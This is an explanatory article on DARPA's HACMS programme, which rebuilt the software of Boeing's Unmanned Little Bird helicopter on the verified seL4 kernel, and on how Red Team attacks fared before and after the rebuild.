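# DARPA's HACMS programme and the Boeing Unmanned Little Bird demonstration

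## The helicopter, the DARPA programme and the break-in of 2013

Between 2012 and 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid a group of companies and research institutes to rebuild the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, hired attackers took over the original software. After the rebuild they tried again, with full administrator rights inside one compartment of the onboard computer, but they could not break out of that compartment or disrupt the aircraft's operation.

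The work was part of a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, or HACMS. Its three managers at DARPA, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), describe it in *The HACMS program* as a bet on formal methods, above all formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that software meets a written specification. Unlike testing, which tries only some of the inputs a program might receive, a proof covers all of them, provided that the specification is right and the assumptions about the rest of the machine hold. The lowest layer of the helicopter's new software was seL4, a kernel with proofs of this sort. A kernel is the core of an operating system, the part that runs with full control of the hardware and decides which memory and devices each program may use.

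### The aircraft

The Unmanned Little Bird (ULB) comes from the H-6 family of light helicopters. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, the engineers who rebuilt it, write in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the basic H-6 is 32 feet long (a little under ten metres) and weighs 4,700 pounds (a little over two tonnes). The ULB is "optionally piloted", meaning it can fly with two pilots, one or none, according to Army Technology's *Unmanned Little Bird helicopter*.

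Sources give the helicopter different names. Boeing (2004) presented it as an MD 530F. Klein, Andronick and colleagues call it an AH-6 in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. DARPA's case study *HACMS* labels it an MH-6 in one caption and the unmanned variant of the AH-6i in the next, and adds that it stood in for the version that US special operations forces use. All these names belong to one family of helicopters, and the differences between them don't affect the software.

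Boeing had the demonstrator in the air from 8 September 2004. On 16 October that year it took off and landed by itself for the first time, with a test pilot on board to watch. The first flight with nobody aboard followed at the US Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona on 30 June 2006, according to a caption in the picture archive of Boeing. It lasted 20 minutes, FlightGlobal reported, and came after more than 450 hours of flying with a safety pilot, the person who can override the autonomous system. (FlightGlobal called this the "first autonomous flight", which fits Boeing's dates only if the word means an empty cockpit.)

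The Unmanned Little Bird was already a mature machine when HACMS began. In July 2012 it made 14 autonomous take-offs and landings from a ship off Florida, and the two safety pilots never had to step in, according to Defaiya's *Boeing Flight Tests Little Bird H-6U* (2012).

### Two computers and one undivided program

The helicopter carries two computers, with a dedicated Ethernet link between them. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. The mission computer, which Boeing calls the Vehicle Specific Module, talks to the ground station and runs payloads such as the video camera. Cofer and colleagues describe the original software of each:

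| | Mission computer | Flight computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | 87,000 lines of C++ | 20,000 lines of C |
| Size of the finished program | about 80 MB | 2 MB |
| Operating system | Gentoo Linux | none; one loop, 50 times a second |
| Processor | x86 | PowerPC |

The flight computer has an old-fashioned design that is easy to reason about. It works through the same list of tasks every 20 milliseconds. The mission computer's program is 40 times larger than the flight computer's, though it has only about four times as many lines of source code. Much of the difference presumably came from third-party libraries.

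Klein and colleagues describe the mission software as monolithic, a single application on top of Linux with no barriers between its parts. C++ does not stop careless code from writing past the end of the memory set aside for incoming data, and an attacker can exploit this mistake by sending data of the right length and content to make the computer run the attacker's own instructions. Those instructions then have all the application's rights, whether the mistake was in the camera code or in the code that accepts commands from the ground. According to DARPA's case study, the same is true of legacy software in general, where an attacker who breaks into one piece gains control of the whole.

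From there, the flight computer was easy to reach, because the mission computer's job is to pass commands to it. The camera can also direct the helicopter's flight. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Darren Cofer of the avionics company Rockwell Collins explains that the camera can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter then orbits that point. The link to the ground was also open by design. It follows STANAG 4586, a protocol that lets any compliant ground station control any compliant unmanned aircraft, so the onboard software has to determine which station's commands to accept.

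One solution is to divide the computer into partitions, whose software can reach the rest of the system only through channels the kernel allows. Old software can run almost unchanged in a partition, inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs a whole operating system, here Linux, as a guest. An attacker who gains root access (full administrator rights) to the guest then controls only the simulated computer. But a single flaw in the kernel could open every partition at once, which is why DARPA was interested in a kernel with proofs.

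### The programme, its partners and the quadcopter

DARPA presented HACMS to possible bidders in Arlington, Virginia, on 21 February 2012. The slides, DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), list Kathleen Fisher as the speaker on the programme itself. The agency wanted vehicles with "high assurance", which DARPA's programme page *HACMS* defines as functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties. Cofer and colleagues hoped to break the habit they call "patch and pray", in which developers wait for someone to find a security hole, fix it, and wait for the next. This approach works badly on office computers and worse on aircraft, where certification rules can make any software change slow and difficult.

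Fisher and colleagues say that two finished pieces of work, seL4 and CompCert, were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS in 2012. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces does what the source program specifies.

The programme ran in three phases of 18 months. At the end of each, the researchers had to hand working vehicles to the Red Team, professional penetration testers whom DARPA had hired to attack them. The Red Team tested both how hard each vehicle was to break into and whether it still did its job, so the researchers could not make a system safe simply by removing its functions. The engineering laboratory Draper led the team. Its final report, *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), names the security company Assured Information Security as the main penetration tester and Oxford University as the partner for analysis tools.

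The aircraft side of HACMS was a project called Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models, or SMACCM. It cost 18 million dollars over four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4. That sum excludes the Red Team, which had its own contract, and a parallel team that worked on ground vehicles. Rockwell Collins led SMACCM and, with the University of Minnesota, built tools for checking a model of the whole system's architecture. The software company Galois handled the flight-control code, for which it created Ivory, a programming language that produces C code free of memory errors. The Australian group, then part of the research institute NICTA and later of its successor Data61, supplied the operating systems. Boeing provided the helicopter and the engineers who knew it.

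HACMS teams worked on pairs of vehicles, one open and one restricted. SMACCM's open vehicle was a small quadcopter, the SMACCMcopter, and its restricted one was the ULB. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that every researcher on the programme could work on the quadcopter, but only Boeing's engineers had access to the helicopter. Researchers tried each method on the quadcopter first, and the Boeing engineers then applied it to the helicopter.

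The quadcopter began as a hobby machine with one small processor and, in the words of Fisher and colleagues, "no security". It was not a copy of the helicopter, so in the second phase the team gave it a separate mission computer. They deliberately put an unverified Linux camera program on that computer, because the ULB would also have to keep some old software that nobody was going to rewrite. The later version used a commercial airframe, the Iris+ from 3D Robotics.

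This arrangement kept the code of a military aircraft out of general circulation. It also tested whether engineers with no training in formal methods could use the tools, which the quadcopter alone could not do. However, it made the result harder for outsiders to judge. They can read the quadcopter's software, but for the helicopter they mostly have to rely on the people who rebuilt it, funded it or attacked it.

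### The baseline attack

Before the rebuilding began, the Red Team spent six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code. It found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It could cut off the quadcopter's legitimate operator in mid-flight and take control. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised, since the manufacturer had probably cared more about ensuring that someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

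According to DARPA's case study, Boeing's engineers were confident that the helicopter was immune to cyber-attack. Cofer and colleagues report that the Red Team compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory faults that involved third-party components. From the first computer the team moved on to the flight computer, again easily by DARPA's account, and then controlled the whole system. Klein and colleagues write that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it to any location they chose.

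Klein and colleagues date the break-in to the helicopter to 2013 but don't name a month. An entry for February 2013 on the Trustworthy Systems page records that the Red Team had taken control of all the baseline "research platforms" in HACMS. That entry may not cover the helicopter, because the same page elsewhere uses "research vehicle" for the open machines and "commercial platform" for the ULB. DARPA's case study presents the break-in as if it came after the first success with the quadcopter, which is hard to reconcile with Draper, Fisher and Cofer, who all put the first assessments at the start of the programme. The case study probably simplifies the order of events for the sake of the story.

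The aircraft had just landed itself on a ship 14 times, yet attackers compromised it in an hour. Klein and colleagues say this was because Boeing had designed it for safety rather than security. Safety engineering traditionally guards against random, independent failures, so a rare combination of faults may be acceptable. An attacker looks for that combination and deliberately causes it. Hours of flawless flying are therefore good evidence about the risk of random failure but almost no evidence about the risk of attack. Third-party code makes the problem worse, because a manufacturer can carefully review its own 87,000 lines and still ship somebody else's mistake.

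Little more detail is public, because Draper put the specifics into separate vehicle assessment reports for the government and only summarised them in its published report. According to the published report, the Red Team gave its findings to the builders, who used them to decide what to fix. Later tests therefore compared the old software with software whose builders had both a list of known vulnerabilities and verified parts. Some of the improvement would have come from the list alone, but how much is unknown because nobody rebuilt a second helicopter by ordinary means for comparison.

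### The threat model

A claim that attackers failed means little unless readers know the rules of the test. For HACMS, Fisher and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the system, including the design process, the architecture and all of the source code, so secrecy could not count as a defence. The Red Team also sat in on design meetings.

The rules on access were stricter. At first the Red Team could attack the vehicle only remotely. Fisher and colleagues justify this restriction because one remote attack can hit many vehicles at once over a wide area, whereas physical tampering on that scale takes far more resources. In the later phases the Red Team could also start from non-critical components on board, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded.

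Several dangers stayed outside the contest altogether:

- **Faulty hardware.** The programme assumed that the hardware was correct. A proof about software describes what happens on a processor that follows its manual, and no longer applies if the chip does something else.
- **Jamming.** Nobody can fence off the radio spectrum, so an attacker can always drown out the ground station or flood the receiver with messages. Cofer and colleagues asked for what was still possible: the aircraft must reject commands without authorisation, and if the link fails it must switch to behaviour planned for that case.
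- **A stolen operator identity.** An authorised user may order a military drone to do anything, including crash. Whoever can pass for that user can therefore do the same, and Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward remedy.

The first two exclusions seem fair for a programme about software bugs. Jamming can cut off the ground station, but it does not give the jammer control of the aircraft. The third is more troubling, since stealing a credential is often easier than breaking a program. The exclusions around the radio link also went beyond stolen identities. Draper reports an early decision to leave many aspects of communications security out of scope, and says that the finished vehicles, "as an unsurprising result", still had communications vulnerabilities.

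## Rebuilding the mission computer on a verified kernel, 2013 to 2015

The engineers divided the old mission software into partitions so that most mistakes would let an attacker compromise only one of them. They then concentrated on the few parts that all the others depended on for security, most importantly the kernel, rather than trying to remove every mistake from the software.

### How seL4 keeps programs apart

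seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the code that must run with full control of the hardware. Device drivers, file systems and network software belong to the kernel in Linux, but on seL4 they run as ordinary programs. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines of code and seL4 at about 10,000. Heiser and two co-authors also went through the known Linux compromises in the most severe class, and concluded that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical.

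A program running on seL4 can use an object only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is a reference to one object with a set of rights over it, such as the right to read it, write to it or send it a message. The objects include threads (roughly, running programs), areas of memory, and endpoints, the ports through which programs exchange messages. The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, so a program can use the ones it holds but cannot forge another. For example, a program needs a capability to another program's thread to stop it.

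On Linux, a program's rights depend mainly on which user it runs as, so a camera program that runs as the administrator can open any file on the machine, whether or not it needs to. seL4 has no such administrator. Someone with root access to a Linux guest on seL4 can reach only what the capabilities of the guest's partition allow.

Klein and colleagues single out two theorems about this mechanism. Both refer to an access control policy, which lists the components of a system and the authority each has over the others. For example, in a system of two components, A and B, joined by one endpoint, the policy could allow A to send to the endpoint and B to receive from it, and give neither any other authority over the other.

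Authority confinement means that no component can ever gain authority that the policy does not already contain, whatever the components do and in whatever order. For instance, B cannot write to A's memory at the start, so it will never be able to.

Integrity means that a component cannot change any data, directly or through the kernel, unless the policy explicitly allows it. A's only authority over B is the right to send, so A can change at most itself, B's message buffer and the state of B's thread.

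A related theorem covers confidentiality. In a suitably configured system, no component can obtain any information about another without permission, though the configuration must meet stricter conditions than for integrity.

A proof of functional correctness connects these theorems to the kernel's C code by showing that the formal specification allows every behaviour of that code. For the ARMv7 family of processors, a further proof extends this to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Heiser lists three remaining assumptions: the hardware works as documented, the specification means what people think it means, and the proof checker is correct. He worries least about the last, because a small core of the checker verifies every proof and has already processed a great many.

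The theorems do not cover what B does with A's messages. If A sends false data and B acts on it, the kernel has still worked correctly and all the theorems hold.

### From one program to several partitions

Klein and colleagues call the procedure "seismic security retrofit", after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes. Heiser calls it "incremental cyber-retrofit". Both credit John Launchbury of DARPA with the name. Klein and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps.

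The engineers began by moving the entire old system, including Linux, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. A program called the virtual machine monitor imitates the hardware that the guest system needs. Each virtual machine has its own copy of the monitor, and seL4 restricts the monitor as tightly as the guest, so a fault in the monitor can crash that guest but cannot open a way into another partition. This step gave the engineers a working system from which they could remove one piece at a time. It added no security by itself, because everything an attacker might want was still inside the same virtual machine.

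The next step in Klein and colleagues' walk-through is to split the software. The mission manager and the ground-station link stay together in one virtual machine, the camera software moves to a second, and the network interface, which both need, becomes a separate small program. They insist that the partitions communicate only through narrow channels that carry nothing unnecessary, since an attacker can misuse anything a channel permits. The number of partitions is a matter of judgement, because adding more strengthens isolation but also means more messages to pass and more old code to separate.

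In the third step, the engineers replaced the virtual machines running the mission manager, communications code and cryptography with native components, which run directly on seL4 without their own operating system. Native components are faster, and the engineers don't have to secure a whole copy of Linux. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine because rewriting it would have taken more effort than the result was worth.

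Finally, the engineers assess the whole system by judging how much confidence each component deserves and what an attacker could do from inside it. Unlike the old program, the new one can include bad code and still be more trustworthy than its worst component.

The account by Cofer and colleagues makes it fairly clear how these steps match the phases of HACMS, though Klein and colleagues do not make the link. In Phase 1 the team put seL4 under the unmodified mission software and its Linux, and drew up a first model of the architecture. Trustworthy Systems records that seL4 with virtualisation was running on the helicopter's platform in March 2014. The splitting and rewriting came in Phase 2, along with new components for authentication and for checking a ground station's authority. That phase ended around the summer of 2015, and in July of that year the helicopter flew with the new system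 on its mission computer. Re-engineering the flight computer was left to Phase 3, and Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins still described it as work to come in May 2016, in Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016).

Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their published walk-through is simplified, and other accounts differ from it in detail. Heiser shows the GPS software as a separate, untrusted component, which Klein and colleagues leave out. They put a WiFi link in the camera's virtual machine, although elsewhere in the same article they mention WiFi as a feature of the quadcopter. Neither account includes the data-logging software that Cofer and colleagues describe on the helicopter. The walk-through explains the method well, but it is a poor source for the exact number of partitions that flew.

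### The tools around the kernel

The kernel enforces whatever capabilities the programs have, including any granted by mistake. Heiser, Klein and Andronick report in *seL4 in Australia* (2020) that two programs and one channel need about 50 kernel objects. Nobody could reliably set up a system the size of the mission computer by hand, since it contains tens of thousands of objects and capabilities by Klein and colleagues' estimate.

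With CAmkES, a tool from the Australian group, an engineer describes the components and the connections between them. CAmkES then automatically generates the code that carries messages over each connection and a complete list of the capabilities each component should hold when the system starts. It also generates a proof that the list permits the connections the engineer described and no others.

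The other tools deal with what happens inside the boxes and whether the diagram is a good one. Cofer and colleagues give an example from the helicopter, whose ground-station protocol, STANAG 4586, assigns a "level of interoperability" to each kind of command. Different commands, such as steering the camera and setting a new waypoint, require different levels. The helicopter must never act on a command from a station whose level is too low, or grant a station a level ruled out by the aircraft's current state or by the permissions fixed before the mission.

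To check this, the engineers first modelled the system in AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language. An AADL model describes processors, programs, interfaces and data flows, but leaves out the code inside each component. They then checked the model with AGREE, a tool from Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota. In AGREE, every component has a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The tool tries to prove that the whole system meets its requirement if every component meets its contract. If the proof fails, AGREE can produce a counterexample, which here would be a sequence of messages that gets an unauthorised command accepted. The engineers verified both rules about authority levels this way.

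That result is about the model. AGREE assumes that the smallest components meet their contracts, which developers must establish by other means, such as testing. Galois's language, Ivory, helps with part of this. Its arrays have fixed lengths, it has no arithmetic on memory addresses, and it forbids the riskiest conversions between data types, so the C code it produces cannot overrun a buffer. An Ivory program can still be wrong. For example, if a programmer compared a station's level with the wrong threshold, the compiler would not report an error.

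The second checker, Resolute, handles claims that are hard to express as formulas. It builds an assurance case, a tree of claims, each supported by further claims or by evidence. Cofer and colleagues give the example of the claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. This claim depends on the encryption being sound and on every command passing through the decryption component before anything executes it. Resolute checks the second condition by tracing message paths through the AADL model, and repeats the check whenever the model changes.

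Trusted Build then turned the model into software that the engineers could load onto the aircraft. It generated the operating-system settings, the priorities and schedules of the programs, and the code for communication between them. This is meant to prevent the common problem of a finished system differing from the design that engineers analysed.

### An attacker in the camera's virtual machine

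Suppose an attacker has root access to the Linux system that runs the camera. Klein and colleagues call this virtual machine the weakest part of the system and expect it to have vulnerabilities. Applying the kernel's theorems to the architecture they describe gives this picture:

| | What the attacker can do | What the attacker cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | See the video, every file and all memory in the virtual machine, and any message that other components send to it | Read the cryptographic keys or the memory of other components |
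| Change | Alter or delete the camera software and Linux itself, and fill the message buffers that the virtual machine may write to | Alter the code or data of other components, or acquire new capabilities |
| Send | Pass any data at all to the mission manager | Send commands directly to the flight computer |

So the operator may lose the camera, or see a false picture.

The channel to the mission manager is the dangerous one, because the camera is allowed to give the helicopter a point to orbit. A compromised camera can send false coordinates, and the kernel will deliver them just as it would true ones, so the mission manager has to check what it receives. Klein and colleagues write that it does, but they do not describe the checks. Rejecting a malformed message or a point outside the permitted airspace is straightforward, but catching a false point plausibly close to the true one is harder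 and would probably require a second source of information.

Later researchers have added defences of this kind to seL4. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) combines the kernel's isolation with runtime monitoring of the software. It addresses attackers who control both the ground station and part of the aircraft's own software.

The network component is ordinary C code, partly from existing libraries, and an attacker who took it over could alter or insert packets. Klein and colleagues argue that such packets still could not pass as authorised commands to the flight computer, because the traffic is encrypted.

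### Where the proofs stopped

The argument that only authorised commands reach the flight computer uses proved results for some steps and ordinary reasoning for others. It also assumes that the cryptography is correct. No single theorem covers the mission computer from its security requirements down to its machine code. Klein and colleagues describe the link between their theorems and the security analysis of the whole system as informal, although they think an end-to-end theorem is feasible.

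Start-up is one weak point. When the machine boots, the kernel hands control to a first program, the initialiser, which has access to all available memory. The initialiser creates the kernel objects and distributes the capabilities from CAmkES's list. If it gave the camera an extra capability by mistake, the kernel would let the camera use it. The team proved that a precise model of the initialiser works correctly, but did not prove this for its code. Klein and colleagues concede that this may look weak beside the other proofs, but add that it already exceeds what the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security, require at their highest level. In 2020 Heiser, Klein and Andronick reported that verification of the code was still under way. The kernel's own boot code, which runs before the initialiser, remains outside the proofs in every configuration, according to seL4's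 *Verified Configurations*.

The proof also had gaps in the code between components. CAmkES offers three kinds of connection: shared memory, simple signals, and remote procedure calls, in which one component calls a function in another. The team had completed its proof for one connector, a remote procedure call. Klein and colleagues expected the proofs for shared memory and signals to be easier, since these are simpler, but had not done them.

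Trusted Build was unverified apart from the code it used for passing messages on seL4. The AGREE proofs about the AADL model apply to the helicopter only if Trusted Build translated the model correctly. No proof rules out a translation error, though such an error would be an accident rather than an attack, and testing might well reveal it.

The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels. Programs that share a processor affect each other's speed, for example by pushing each other's data out of its fast cache memory, and a patient observer can sometimes infer secrets from the delays. In principle, an attacker in the camera's virtual machine might learn something about the cryptographic keys without reading the memory that holds them.

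Hardware devices can also bypass the kernel. Many write to memory without going through the processor, so a guest that controls a device directly might use it to reach another partition. Klein and colleagues point out that developers can restrict such devices with a unit built into processors, but none of seL4's verified configurations takes that unit into account.

### Which processor and which kernel flew

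The original mission computer had an x86 processor, the type found in most desktop computers. seL4 runs on x86, but its proofs do not automatically carry over from one kind of processor to another. In 2018 Klein and colleagues reported that only the ARMv7 version had the full set of proofs, from security theorems to machine code.

It is unclear which processor and kernel build flew on the rebuilt helicopter. Cofer and colleagues name the original x86 processor but mention no replacement, although they identify the quadcopter's processor as an ARM Cortex-A15. The project's 314-page final report, *Secure mathematically-assured composition of control models* (2017), by Cofer, Backes and colleagues, is the most likely place to find the answer, though its abstract does not mention a processor.

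Whichever processor Boeing used, the full set of proofs probably did not cover the kernel on the helicopter. If Boeing kept the x86 processor, no proof for it was finished at the time of the flights. The seL4 developers announced a proof of functional correctness for 64-bit x86 in 2018, and said it did not cover the security theorems, the machine code, or Intel's hardware support for virtual machines and for restricting devices. *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* (Heiser, 2019) marked the security theorems and virtual machines on x86 with "no plans".

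If Boeing switched to ARM, the kernel's verification was better but still incomplete. The camera's Linux needed the version of the kernel that supports virtual machines, and the team did not finish verifying that version for ARMv7 until 2017. According to the seL4 developers' published list of known caveats, this proof covers functional correctness but not the security theorems.

Heiser says nobody should claim verification for a kernel that lacks a proof for their platform, or for one they have modified. Heiser adds that such a kernel still deserves more confidence than almost any other operating system, because it shares much of its code with a verified version. The helicopter's kernel seems to fit that description. Authority confinement and integrity were strong reasons to expect its partitions to hold, but direct evidence that they did has to come from the attacks on the aircraft.

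## The test flights and the attacks, 2015 to 2017

The Red Team received its first rebuilt aircraft, the quadcopter, around the end of 2013. The team had six weeks, all the source code and permission to attack by radio, and it found no way in. According to Fisher and colleagues, the quadcopter then ran about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and its builders had proved that it would drop every malformed or unauthenticated message. A penetration tester at DARPA said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

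This test was less demanding than later ones. The quadcopter still had one processor and carried no unverified Linux software. The attackers had to start from outside the system, and Galois had just used Ivory to rewrite the code that handled messages from the ground. The helicopter would have to keep some of its old software, so it needed a harder test that assumed an attacker had already broken into that software.

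### The helicopter's first flight with seL4

According to Trustworthy Systems, the helicopter flew in July 2015 with seL4 on its mission computer. The flight computer had not yet been re-engineered. Fisher and colleagues write that the helicopter's flight tests took place 18 months earlier than planned. One phase lasted 18 months, so the original plan was presumably to fly the new software only at the end of the programme.

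The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. Fisher and colleagues take this to show that formally verified code can perform well enough for real use. The pilot's observation is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the software that kept the helicopter stable ran on the other computer. Slow code on the mission computer would mainly have made the helicopter slower to follow its route and its orders from the ground. None of the published accounts mentions an attack during this flight.

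### Six weeks with root access

At the end of Phase 2, in the summer of 2015, the Red Team from Draper and Assured Information Security assessed both aircraft, again with six weeks and the full source code. Its first task, as before, was to break in remotely, and it failed.

For the second task, the builders let the Red Team start with root access to the Linux partition, so it could install any program there and run it with administrator rights. On the quadcopter, this partition held the camera application and had access to the low-level drivers for the camera and the WiFi hardware. Boeing had set up the helicopter in a similar way. Everyone expected that the attackers could wreck the camera software, and the test was whether they could do anything worse. Fisher and colleagues report that they could neither break out of the partition nor disrupt the operation of the vehicles in any way.

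Other accounts from the time confirm that the helicopter was part of the security tests. Gernot Heiser of the Australian group told Computerworld that professional penetration testers had tried to compromise it and failed. He acknowledged that an attacker can compromise parts of the system, but said the essential controls remain intact. Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* places the helicopter at a Boeing facility in Arizona during the test. Aviation Today reported in May 2016 that the hackers had not yet broken into anything HACMS had produced, though the only software the article mentions them receiving after each phase is the quadcopter's.

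Kathleen Fisher, who had started the programme at DARPA, was not surprised by the result. Fisher told Quanta Magazine that there was a machine-checked proof that the Red Team could not leave the partition, and that the team's failure to do so was "consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check". For the helicopter, the test was more valuable than this suggests, because the proofs probably did not fully cover its kernel and left gaps around it. An attacker with root access to a guest system and its drivers is well placed to look for mistakes in those gaps.

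Skilled attackers who had the source code failed to escape the partition in six weeks, which is good evidence that it was hard to escape. The strength of that evidence depends on what they tried, which the public accounts do not list.

### The attack on the quadcopter in flight

The Red Team also attacked the quadcopter in flight. Fisher and colleagues describe a full-scale attack launched from the team's foothold on board. It destroyed the camera application, but everything the aircraft needed to fly kept working.

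They call the target "SMACCMPilot", the name of the quadcopter's flight software, so they almost certainly mean the quadcopter. The occasion may have been the demonstration day in August 2015, when, according to Trustworthy Systems, the quadcopter carried its new seL4 mission computer with a Linux system on it for the Red Team to attack.

The kernel's integrity theorem guarantees that one partition cannot alter another's data, but not that each partition will get enough processor time. An attacker who cannot touch the mission software might still try to delay it by keeping the processor or a shared channel busy. A half-second delay that may go unnoticed in a bench test can matter in flight, although the quadcopter's stability was never at risk in quite this way, because a separate flight computer handled it.

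### New software for the flight computer

In Phase 3 the engineers turned to the helicopter's flight computer. Boeing's own Little Bird programme had moved its software from the original single loop to VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system, designed to run each task on time. This doubled the code to about 40,000 lines.

VxWorks has no proofs like those of seL4, whereas the quadcopter's flight computer used eChronos, a small verified system from the Australian group. Cofer and colleagues admit that VxWorks was "not optimal" but say the helicopter's hardware made it necessary. They considered it acceptable because the mission computer, which ran seL4, sat between the flight computer and the outside world.

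This is reasonable against radio attacks, which have to go through the mission computer first. But the attackers in 2013 had reached the flight computer by that route, so the argument depends heavily on the mission computer being secure. Even a secure mission computer gives no protection against somebody who can plug a device directly into the flight computer.

The engineers did not leave the flight software as it was. They modelled its architecture in AADL and rewrote two parts in Ivory:

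- **The outer control loops.** In an autopilot, outer loops typically work out what speed and attitude the aircraft needs in order to follow its route, and inner loops move the controls to achieve them.
- **The input and output code.** Messages from the mission computer arrive here, so a memory error in this code would be especially useful to an attacker who had got that far.

They also added two safeguards, a check for whether the helicopter is on the ground and a geofence, which overrides the rest of the software if the aircraft is about to leave a defined area. Fisher and colleagues say that the builders proved both safeguards functionally correct, and that seL4 protects them from tampering. The safeguards presumably ran on the mission computer, since the flight computer ran VxWorks.

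The geofence partly protects against a compromised camera sending the helicopter a false point to orbit, which partitions cannot prevent. It stops the helicopter at the boundary whatever the cause, so it doesn't have to detect that the point is false. A false point inside the boundary could still misdirect the helicopter.

### The flights of February 2017

In February 2017, according to Klein and colleagues, the helicopter took off from a Boeing facility in Mesa, Arizona, and flew a routine mission around the nearby hills autonomously. A safety pilot was on board, as the Federal Aviation Administration requires, but did not touch the controls. This time the helicopter also carried hostile software. Cofer and colleagues write that it flew several sorties with cyber-attacks, and they describe two.

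The first attack came through a USB socket. US military systems usually restrict such sockets, as Aviation Today noted in 2017, but the Little Bird has one for the drive that records its flight data. In Nextgov's *How Do You Protect a Helicopter From a Hacker?*, Jason Graham, who led the helicopter's software work at Boeing, describes the attacker as a "malicious maintainer" who plugs something in while the aircraft is on the ramp before launch. The Red Team built a virus for this attack.

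On the old software, the virus infected the data-logging program and spread from there to the program that controls the camera. It then sent the camera a command to stow itself. The helicopter was using the camera for guidance, so the operators had to abort the mission. On the new software, the data-logging and camera programs each ran in their own partition with their own copy of Linux, separate from the flight-critical software. The virus infected the data-logging program but did not spread beyond it.

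The second attack imitated a compromised supplier. The camera software arrived already containing malicious code that tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into a simulated no-fly zone. Cofer and colleagues say the final software stopped this attack as well. They don't describe its effect on the old software, but their wording implies that the attack succeeded there, as one would expect in an undivided program.

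It is less clear which defence stopped the second attack. The partition kept the malicious code from overwriting the waypoints, but if the code sent false guidance instead, the mission manager's checks or the geofence had to stop it. Fisher and colleagues credit both the new safeguards and the earlier improvements. They also state the result more narrowly than most accounts do, saying that neither the maintainer nor the camera could make the helicopter leave its intended zone of operations.

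Nextgov reports that, after the infection, a second team "deployed HACMS software to regain control". This does not fit the other accounts, in which the partitions were in place before the infection and the helicopter never lost control. The reporter probably combined two demonstrations, one on the old software and one on the new.

Both attacks went beyond the programme's original threat model, which assumed that attackers had no physical access to the aircraft. They were also demonstrations more than tests, because the builders knew what was coming. The virus did the same things to both versions of the software, which made the comparison clear. But a virus that relies on moving freely between programs will fail once there are barriers, and a real attacker would study the barriers and adapt. The six weeks in 2015 are better evidence about such an attacker. The flights also showed that a real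 helicopter could finish its mission with malicious code running on its main computer.

The quadcopter had a similar pair of demonstrations. In the first, Aviation Today reports, the attackers got in over an unprotected WiFi link and used a memory flaw in the camera software to reach the drone's encryption keys. They replaced the keys with their own, cut into the video feed and took over the aircraft from their own ground station. In the second, with the partitions in place, the same WiFi link gave access only to the camera. The programme held its final demonstration in Sterling, Virginia, in April 2017, and Trustworthy Systems lists videos of both aircraft at that event.

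### The Red Team's verdict

The Red Team last assessed the vehicles at the end of Phase 3. In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the team found that the vehicles could withstand most kinds of attack "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the formally verified components it examined in that phase.

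Ivory and seL4 are designed to prevent these kinds of mistake, so the finding is a direct check on the tools. It applies only to the verified components. Draper reports that the vehicles as a whole had an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack, but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme.

The builders' summaries give little sign that the Red Team kept finding vulnerabilities to fix. Cofer and colleagues say that the assessments found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft, and Fisher writes that the Red Team never again managed to disrupt the re-engineered vehicles. But Draper says that the assessments between phases and the regular work with the builders turned up many additional vulnerabilities, which the builders then removed. These statements can all be true, because Draper's covers the ground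 vehicles and the parts that nobody had rewritten, and a vulnerability may be real without being enough for a successful attack.

Draper gives the example of a replay attack, in which the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Somebody had found the vulnerability by hand, and Draper then showed that its analysis tools could also find it in the C code that Galois's tools had generated. Ivory does not prevent this kind of mistake, because the program handles memory correctly and does what its programmer wrote, but the programmer did not allow for an old message being sent again.

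### Which aircraft did the Red Team attack in the air?

In a more dramatic version of the story, hackers try to seize the helicopter in mid-air with people on board. The sources support parts of this version to different degrees. Besides those already discussed, the seL4 developers' *History* page gives a short account.

| Account | Aircraft attacked in flight | Where the attack started |
| --- | --- | --- |
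| Fisher and colleagues | Quadcopter, at the end of Phase 2 | Linux partition, with root access |
| Cofer and colleagues | Helicopter, and separately the quadcopter | Helicopter: USB device and tampered camera software. Quadcopter: radio link |
| Klein and colleagues | Helicopter, February 2017 | USB device and camera software; Red Team had root access to the camera's virtual machine |
| DARPA | Helicopter, with two test pilots | Camera partition |
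| seL4 | Helicopter, at the end of the project | Camera feed, with the means to crash its virtual machine |

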